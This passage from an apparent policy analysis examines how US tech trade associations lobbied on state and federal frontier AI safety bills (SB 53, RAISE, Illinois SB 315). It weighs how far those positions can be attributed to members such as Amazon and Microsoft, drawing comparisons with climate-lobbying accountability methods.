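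On 19 November, Trahan announced that the bill would change from a maximum standard to a minimum one, so that more protective state laws would survive. Two other proposals would also preserve stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Congress had passed none of the three by early December.

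| Federal proposal | Effect on stronger state laws | Enforceable safety duties | Associations | Amazon and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Blocked for ten years | None | INCOMPAS in favour | Lobbyists for both reportedly in favour |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Blocked for three years if they specifically regulate model development | Frameworks, incident reports, licensed audits | BSA, TechNet, NetChoice and ITI welcomed it; NetChoice objected to the audits | Unconfirmed |
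| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Blocked indefinitely on three subjects | Frameworks, incident reports, yearly audits, emergency orders | TechNet favoured a federal framework | Unconfirmed |
| FRONTIER Act, announced revision, November 2026 | Survive | Government could block dangerous models; no binding safety standards | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| MONITOR Act, late 2026 | Survive | Approval before release | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
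| SAFE AI Act draft, late 2026 | Survive | Evaluators inside companies; liability to third parties | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Support for any of the last three would be good evidence that an association wanted binding federal rules, because it would get no relief from state laws in return. Opposition would be harder to interpret. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft ever promised to seek a government's approval before releasing a model, so an association could oppose the MONITOR Act without contradicting either company's pledges. The revised FRONTIER Act is a fairer test because it is closer to what both companies say they do, but its sponsors had not published the full text by 29 November, and an association might reasonably wait for the text before taking a position.

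Views on federal duties may also have changed for good reasons. Bullock describes a marked shift in Washington after Anthropic announced Mythos, including among officials who had spent months dismissing the risks. An association that wanted only a moratorium in 2025 could have wanted safety rules by June 2026. A researcher should therefore date its federal positions as carefully as its state letters.

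### CCIA's case for one rulebook

CCIA, whose board includes Amazon, was still arguing for a single national standard in late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast set out CCIA's case ahead of a 1 December debate on preemption in which Schruers was due to speak. By then the industry had lost in the Senate, and CCIA had also lost in Connecticut. It opposed a broad AI bill at a hearing there in March and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it in May, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it. The latest setback was Trahan's decision to change the federal standard from a limit on state rules to a minimum that states could exceed.

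CCIA's main evidence on cost is a November 2025 estimate by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion (94%) of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption. The figure is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth rather than a measure of what companies spend to comply with different state laws. It also depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

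Even if the estimate is right, it is of little use for judging frontier safety laws. SB 53 and RAISE regulate the few companies that train the largest models, not the hospitals, banks and shops whose adoption of AI would produce most of the growth. State rules might slow adoption indirectly if they delayed new models or made them more expensive, but the estimate doesn't separate that effect from the effects of laws on hiring, privacy or chatbots.

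Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131 (about 12%). The larger number gives a fair idea of the workload of CCIA's lobbyists, but companies have to comply only with the bills that become law.

On 1 December, CCIA released a report on state AI legislation in 2026. The announcement, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), argues that differing definitions, obligations and enforcement standards can raise compliance costs, but gives no figure. CCIA's state policy director, Megan Stokes, called for "a consistent national approach" and "targeted, practical safeguards". Neither phrase commits CCIA to audits, incident reports or published frameworks.

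### How much of a patchwork there is

The associations are right that states regulate AI in many different ways. More than 100 AI bills became law in 38 states in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to automated hiring, according to Shaw. State laws on frontier safety differ much less. Three states have them, and Bullock calls their transparency provisions "substantially identical". New York largely adopted California's text. CSIS also sees signs of an "emerging consensus" around safety frameworks.

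A developer could probably write one framework for California, New York and Illinois and report every incident by the earliest deadline that applied. It would still have to register and pay fees in New York and, from 2028, hire an auditor to comply with Illinois's law. These requirements add costs, but the company could still comply with all three laws, because neither California's nor New York's prevents it from commissioning an audit. A national standard without audits would save companies money mainly by removing a safeguard rather than duplicated work.

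State laws could diverge further. New York's new office can write more rules, and if several states required audits to different standards, a company might have to pay for several audits of the same framework. The associations have a good argument for acting before that happens, and it is stronger than their complaint about existing laws.

Another good argument for federal law has little to do with companies' costs. Bullock points out that Illinois requires auditors to be competent and follow accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules. Developers choose and pay the auditors, who may compete to be the least demanding. The Commerce Department could license auditors and set minimum standards. It could also require better frameworks than California can. Bullock's example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" document.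 These points support a federal law with stronger duties than the states have imposed, but they don't support a moratorium.

Waiting for such a law also leaves a gap in regulation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Congress has introduced many AI bills but made limited progress towards enacting them. If California had followed the coalition's advice in August 2024 and left the subject to Congress, it would have waited more than two years without a binding federal framework. A ceiling also prevents states from responding to dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress wrote the law, which is a serious drawback for a technology that changes so quickly.

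Many critics of the June draft wanted a federal floor rather than a ceiling. A letter published by Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it". A floor would protect the public better, but the industry could fairly complain that it adds a federal set of rules to the three it already has. SB 53 contains a partial solution, since it lets California accept an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. If other states did the same, and all of them included frameworks and audits, a company could satisfy every state by complying with one sufficiently strong federal law, and Congress would not have to preempt state law.

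## Deciding how far an association speaks for its members

Knowing what an association asked for, whether in a statehouse or in Congress, does not settle what any one member wanted. Critics who use an association's letter against a member usually rely on four premises and a conclusion:

1. The company pledged to follow a safety practice.
2. The bill would have bound the company to that practice.
3. The association opposed the bill.
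4. The company funds the association.
5. So the company opposed being bound to its own pledge.

The first premise is true of Amazon and Microsoft for safety frameworks, but not for every duty in the bills. Senator Wiener's office asserted the second in a press release on the California State Senate website, which said SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". That is fair for frameworks and safety tests, but not for incident-reporting deadlines. The third premise is too blunt for a group that registered as "oppose unless amended". The fourth is useful only if the payment and the letter date from about the same time.

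The conclusion can be false even when all four premises are true. Anthropic had pledged to publish a safety framework and had joined TechNet, but it supported SB 53 while TechNet was asking for changes. Unless Anthropic had left TechNet by then, it satisfied the premises about as well as Amazon did.

The argument also assumes that the company shared the association's position. That holds if the company asked for the letter or voted for it, but not if it merely let the association send it.

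Funding an association is not evidence of what a company wanted, but a critic could argue with good reason that whoever pays for lobbying is responsible for it. A company that keeps paying an association after learning of its position ought to be able to explain why. A critic can accurately say that "Amazon helped to fund three groups that asked for changes to SB 53", which is enough for many purposes.

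A harder objection to answer is that companies use associations partly so that nobody can trace a position to them. Axios (2024) reported that growing companies want groups like TechNet for support and to fight off bills they oppose. If critics must prove what happened in a private meeting, the companies that disclose least will look best. A researcher can partly address this by asking the company for its position and publishing the question along with any refusal to answer. A refusal is still weak evidence of opposition, because companies decline to comment for many reasons.

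### How associations settle their positions

Associations use several methods, often in combination, and a member's silence means something different under each:

- A board may vote on a position, but boards more often approve general priorities and leave particular bills to others. A director may never have seen the letter.
- A policy committee, made up of members' own lobbyists and lawyers, may go through bills one by one. The companies that turn up have the most influence.
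- Staff may send round a draft and treat it as agreed if nobody objects by a deadline. Membership then shows at most that the company did not block the letter.
- Staff may decide for themselves, within principles that members accepted when they joined.

Chamber of Progress says its corporate partners have no vote or veto. In February 2026 its senior director for Europe, Kay Jebelli, added that the group does not speak for individual partners and keeps to its principles "even when our partners disagree" (Chamber of Progress (2026)). Jebelli was answering a report that accused large technology companies of lobbying through such groups, so the statement was in the group's interest. Partners can also influence a group without a vote, since they can stop paying. But if the group's description is right, its opposition to SB 53 is poor evidence of Amazon's view.

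TechNet, by contrast, tells prospective members that its teams lobby "on behalf of our member companies". Its positions are therefore better evidence of the members' views as a group, although some members may not have agreed with them.

No known public account explains how TechNet, CCIA, CalChamber or BSA settled its position on any of the three bills, but some clues are available. An association reports in the governance section of its Form 990 whether members elect the board and whether any decisions need their approval, and it explains the answers in an attached schedule. Its bylaws, if public, may describe the committees. A researcher can also ask the association who drafted a letter, whether there was a vote and whether any member dissented. Legislators' aides are worth asking too, since they often know which companies came to the meetings.

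An association can adopt its most hostile member's view of a bill even if most members don't share it. Suppose a bill would be expensive for two of an association's twenty members and make no difference to the rest. Only those two send lawyers to the committee and offer a draft. A member that mildly favours the bill has little reason to object, because it may want the two companies' help with another bill next month. The association then opposes the bill, though eighteen of its members hardly thought about it.

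Letters also tend to accumulate objections, because the other members lose nothing when one more is added. This may be why the requests from CalChamber's coalition on SB 53 ranged from the definition of a contractor to the theft of model weights. If so, any single request is a poor guide to what a particular member cared about.

Under a strict unanimity rule, by contrast, one member that supports a bill can block a letter opposing it. An association with divided members therefore says nothing, and if it does oppose a bill, every member has at least accepted that position. TechNet's apparent silence on RAISE would fit such a rule, but it would also fit a decision to leave New York to other groups.

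Associations may also claim to speak for people outside their membership. In its letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, CalChamber's coalition said the bill would hurt start-ups, small businesses and academics, "as opposed to the interests of Big Tech". The coalition had an obvious reason to put it that way, since large technology companies attract less sympathy than start-ups. Still, anyone who attributes the letter to Amazon has to explain why they exclude this passage.

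### A test in Illinois

In 2026 Illinois provided an unusually clear test of whether members share their associations' positions. The state's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, takes most of its duties from California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check their compliance. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to mandate such audits. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, the House passed it unanimously a week later, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

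*Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. Requests from Anthropic and others led to amendments that clarified who could carry out an audit, what it should cover and how to protect proprietary information.

Five industry groups objected to the audits. Ninia Linero of TechNet told a Senate committee on 20 May that the bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Two days later, the Consumer Technology Association (2026) wrote that there were too few qualified auditors and that the bill did not distinguish risky models from safe ones. It also wanted Illinois to wait for results from California and New York. NetChoice (2026) asked a House committee to reject the bill or at least remove the audits. The American Innovators Network, which had campaigned against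 RAISE, called the audits an expense that start-ups couldn't afford, although the bill's main duties applied only to companies with over $500 million in revenue.

CCIA and NetChoice then asked for a veto. Amy Bos of NetChoice suggested that Pritzker could instead remove the section on audits through an "amendatory veto", in which an Illinois governor returns a bill with proposed changes (Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) dealt only with the audits and asked Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia had decided to do. The study would establish whether credible auditors existed, what standards they would apply and whether the state should license them. These are sensible questions, and the bill left about eighteen months after its signing to answer them.

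OpenAI and Anthropic therefore disagreed with the associations more about the audits than about the rest of the bill. NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026) reported that industry groups largely did not oppose the bill's goals. But the two developers supported the bill with the audits included.

TechNet is the only one of the five groups that either developer is known to have joined. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, also names OpenAI as a TechNet member in *The United States*, its account of technology lobbying, but no dated list for May 2026 includes either company. If both still belonged, a rule that attributed TechNet's objection to every member would have been wrong about both. Neither is known to have criticised TechNet by name, but their testimony made the disagreement public.

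SB 315 also shows that inferring a company's position from the groups it funds can produce a contradiction. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, Andreessen Horowitz backs both the American Innovators Network, which opposed the bill, and Leading the Future, whose advocacy arm, Build American AI, expressed support for it after it passed.

These cases show that members can disagree with their associations, but not that they often do, because public dissent is easy to find and quiet agreement leaves no record. OpenAI's support for SB 315 also does not mean that it supports every safety bill. Earlier in the same session, it backed SB 3444, which would have shielded frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed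 that bill. If OpenAI's position can vary this much between two bills in one legislature, a researcher can hardly infer Amazon's position on SB 53 from its membership of TechNet.

### A scale of evidence

Attributing an association's position to its members is easier to discuss as a matter of degree. The scale below runs from a financial link alone to a company's own words, and gives the most that a writer can fairly claim from each kind of evidence.

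| Level | Evidence | What a writer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company belonged to or paid the association at about the time it took the position | The company helped to fund a group that opposed the bill |
| 2 | The company also had a seat on the group's board or council | The company helped to run a group that opposed the bill |
| 3 | The company lobbied on the same bill in its own name | Both lobbied on the bill; if the company's requests are known and match, both asked for the same change |
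| 4 | Minutes, emails or a participant's account connect the company with the position | The company helped to shape the group's position, or voted for it |
| 5 | The company states its own position or admits that the group spoke for it | The company opposed the bill |

OpenAI reached the top level on SB 1047. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions but wrote that it was joining others in "respectfully opposing" the bill, mainly because it wanted federal regulation instead. A direct statement like this from a company overrides any weaker evidence, including what its associations wrote.

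Level 3 evidence needs care because a company and its association can work on the same bill for different ends. SOMO quotes a witness who counted about a hundred lobbyists in California's Capitol in the last days of the 2025 session, half of them trying to defeat a bill on automated decisions. Staff lobbyists from large technology companies worked alongside TechNet and BSA. This is good evidence that companies and associations lobby side by side in Sacramento, but it cannot raise anyone's level on SB 53 because it concerns another bill.

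Several memberships do not justify a higher level, because evidence counts only to the extent that it would be more likely if the company opposed the bill than if it didn't. Amazon funds hundreds of groups, so one of them will probably oppose almost any technology bill. Amazon would also have good reasons to pay TechNet whatever it thought of SB 53, since TechNet lobbies in all fifty states, tracks bills and arranges meetings with policymakers.

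As a hypothetical example, suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Amazon opposed a bill. If Amazon's association is 1.2 times as likely to oppose the bill when Amazon does as when Amazon doesn't, learning of the association's opposition raises the estimate to about 55%. If Amazon is 50 times as likely to send a letter of opposition when it opposes the bill as when it doesn't, such a letter raises the estimate to about 98%. Opposition from ten associations that share members and sign each other's letters is much weaker evidence than opposition from ten independent associations.

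The table applies the scale to the three main bills and to SB 315.

| Bill | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | No level established: membership of the opposing groups in 2024 is unconfirmed, and there is no known letter | Level 3, with its position unknown: it sent legislators its own letter. Level 1 through the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which it paid in the year to June 2024 |
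| SB 53 (2025) | Level 1 through CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet (oppose unless amended), and through Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group (opposed). Level 2 is possible, but its board and council seats are unconfirmed for 2025 | Level 1 through BSA, which named it as a member in the letter itself |
| RAISE (2025) | Level 1 through four associations that signed the May letter, and through Tech:NYC | Level 1 at most, through BSA and Tech:NYC; neither record of membership has quite the right date |
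| SB 315 (2026) | Level 2 through TechNet, on whose council it had a seat in June 2026; possibly also through CCIA | No level established: BSA's position on the bill is unconfirmed |

Neither company reaches level 4 or 5 on any of the bills. Microsoft comes closest with its letter on SB 1047. Few facts about the letter are known, but The Markup reported that it contained little about the bill's whistleblower protections.

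To show that Amazon went back on a pledge, a critic needs strong evidence of Amazon's involvement on a bill that overlaps with its pledges. The evidence of involvement is strongest on SB 315, but the accusation is weakest there because TechNet and CCIA objected to the bill's audits, and Amazon had promised only to use outside experts in its tests, not to let an auditor check whether it kept its promises. SB 53 overlaps more with Amazon's pledges, but the evidence of Amazon's involvement is thinner.

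### How the AI Safety Index counts TechNet

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to score companies on their lobbying. The latest edition, published in July 2026, grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. It does not grade Amazon or Microsoft, but its treatment of Google is a useful precedent because applying the same method to Amazon would produce a similar result.

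One indicator in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers each company's engagement with AI safety laws, including participation in trade associations that lobby on safety. Under SB 53, Google's entry records that TechNet, an "industry group" that "represents Google", opposed the bill as too broad and as a threat to trade secrets and security. The entry gives no statement by Google itself. It first appeared in the winter 2025 edition and remained in the 2026 edition, which also records CCIA's opposition to Illinois's SB 315 under both Google and Meta.

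There is a reasonable case for counting an association's lobbying when scoring its members. The indicator measures participation in lobbying, and Google participates in TechNet, where it has a seat on the council. If an index ignored associations, a company could improve its score by moving its lobbying into them. Counting associations also gives members a reason to speak up when they disagree with an association's position.

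The institute does not apply the rule evenly. Meta also lists TechNet among its associations, yet its entry for SB 53 is "No public stance". OpenAI's entry is the same, although it had joined TechNet too. The institute rightly credits Anthropic, another member, with its endorsement, because a company's own statement is better evidence than its association's position. But if TechNet's position is evidence about Google, it is also evidence about Meta and OpenAI. The institute could defend the difference if Google had played a larger part in TechNet's work on SB 53, but the entry cites no evidence of that.

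The entry also describes TechNet as having opposed SB 53 but omits its offer to drop its opposition in return for amendments. The index is even blunter about RAISE, stating that Meta "opposed RAISE Act through multiple affiliated groups". Separate reports describe Meta and Google lobbying directly on bills like RAISE, and these would have been better evidence.

Nobody outside the panel can tell how much, if at all, the TechNet entry lowered Google's grade. Reviewers gave one grade for each area, with no fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute kept individual grades confidential. Lobbying is one of ten indicators in the information sharing area, and the overall grade is an average of the six areas. If the reviewers had weighted the ten indicators equally, Google's entire record on AI safety laws would have made up a sixtieth of its overall grade. Google and OpenAI both received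 a B- for information sharing, so the different treatment of TechNet led to no visible difference in their grades for that area.

The institute also supported SB 1047, so it is not a neutral observer. One of its seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored the bill. This doesn't make the entries wrong, and the institute publishes its evidence so that others can check it.

A fairer rule would list a company's direct and indirect lobbying in separate columns, record each association's position next to every member's name, and mark the strength of each link. A member could remove the entry by stating a different position. TechNet's request for amendments would then appear next to Google, Meta and OpenAI as weak evidence of their positions, and Anthropic's endorsement would replace it in Anthropic's entry.

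### What happened with climate pledges

Investors and researchers faced the same problem over climate change, when companies that had promised to cut emissions belonged to associations that fought climate laws. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying, developed a method close to the rule just described. Its analysts score a company's own statements and submissions against the policies needed according to climate science. They score its associations separately, giving more weight to those in which the company has a closer role, such as a board seat. They use both scores to assign the company a grade from A+ to F.

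Amazon's profile shows why it helps to score a company's own positions separately from those of its associations. InfluenceMap finds Amazon's own positions on climate policy broadly positive, though it finds limited evidence of direct engagement since 2023. Amazon also belongs to several American associations with consistently negative positions, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers, and to European ones with positive positions. On climate, at least, the positions of Amazon's American associations have been a poor guide to its own.

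Companies' lobbying often conflicts with their pledges. In a 2023 study, InfluenceMap compared the climate commitments of nearly 300 of the world's largest companies with their lobbying, and judged that 58% were at risk of "net zero greenwash". That judgment rests on InfluenceMap's own view of good climate policy. The study also did not examine how associations had reached their positions, so it could show a mismatch but not whether the companies had wanted one.

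Campaigners and companies have tried several remedies, and all of them could work for AI.

In an alignment review, a company compares each association's positions with its own, publishes the differences and explains what it will do about them. But the company conducts the review itself, so it can conclude that it is "partly aligned" with a group that is fighting its stated policy.

A member can dissent publicly by writing to legislators or the press to distance itself from an association's letter. Nike went further in 2009, when it gave up its seat on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's board over climate policy. It remained a member so that it could argue its case in the Chamber's committees.

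**Resignation.** Apple left the Chamber altogether the same year. The French oil company Total left the American Petroleum Institute in 2021 after reviewing its climate positions. Leaving makes a company's view unmistakable, but it also removes a moderate member, which may make it easier for the rest to agree on outright opposition.

In 2020, 53% of the votes at Chevron's annual meeting supported a shareholder proposal for a report on whether the company's lobbying, including through associations, was consistent with the Paris climate agreement. About 64% supported a similar proposal at ExxonMobil the next year. Such votes are usually advisory, and while they can lead a company to disclose more, they can't force it to leave an association.

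### Whether Amazon or Microsoft has tried any of this on AI

Neither Amazon nor Microsoft is known to have published a review of its associations' positions on frontier AI laws, disowned a letter on one of the bills or left an association over AI policy. Their standard disclaimers about not always agreeing with the groups they fund do not count as dissent, because they apply to every association and every bill.

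David Zapolsky checks Amazon's payments to trade associations every year, which is a first step toward a review, but the company doesn't publish any conclusions about the associations' positions.

Shareholders may find it harder to press for more. PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)*, published on a website for responsible investors, describes an investor campaign before Amazon's annual meeting on 20 May 2026 over the company's decision to leave certain shareholder proposals off the ballot. The investors blamed the board's nominating committee, whose members over the previous year were the board's three longest-serving independent directors. The dispute concerned Amazon's handling of proposals in general, so it is not evidence of a campaign about AI lobbying. Amazon told the Business and Human Rights Centre, a non-profit, that it takes shareholder proposals seriously.

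When BSA or TechNet next writes about a frontier AI bill, a member that disagrees can send the same committee a short letter with its own position, or ask the association to note that its members are divided. This is the simplest remedy, and it doesn't need shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic did much more in Illinois by testifying. A shareholder who wants to know where Amazon stood could ask it to list every state frontier AI bill since 2024 on which an association it funds took a position, and to state for each whether it agreed, disagreed or took no part.
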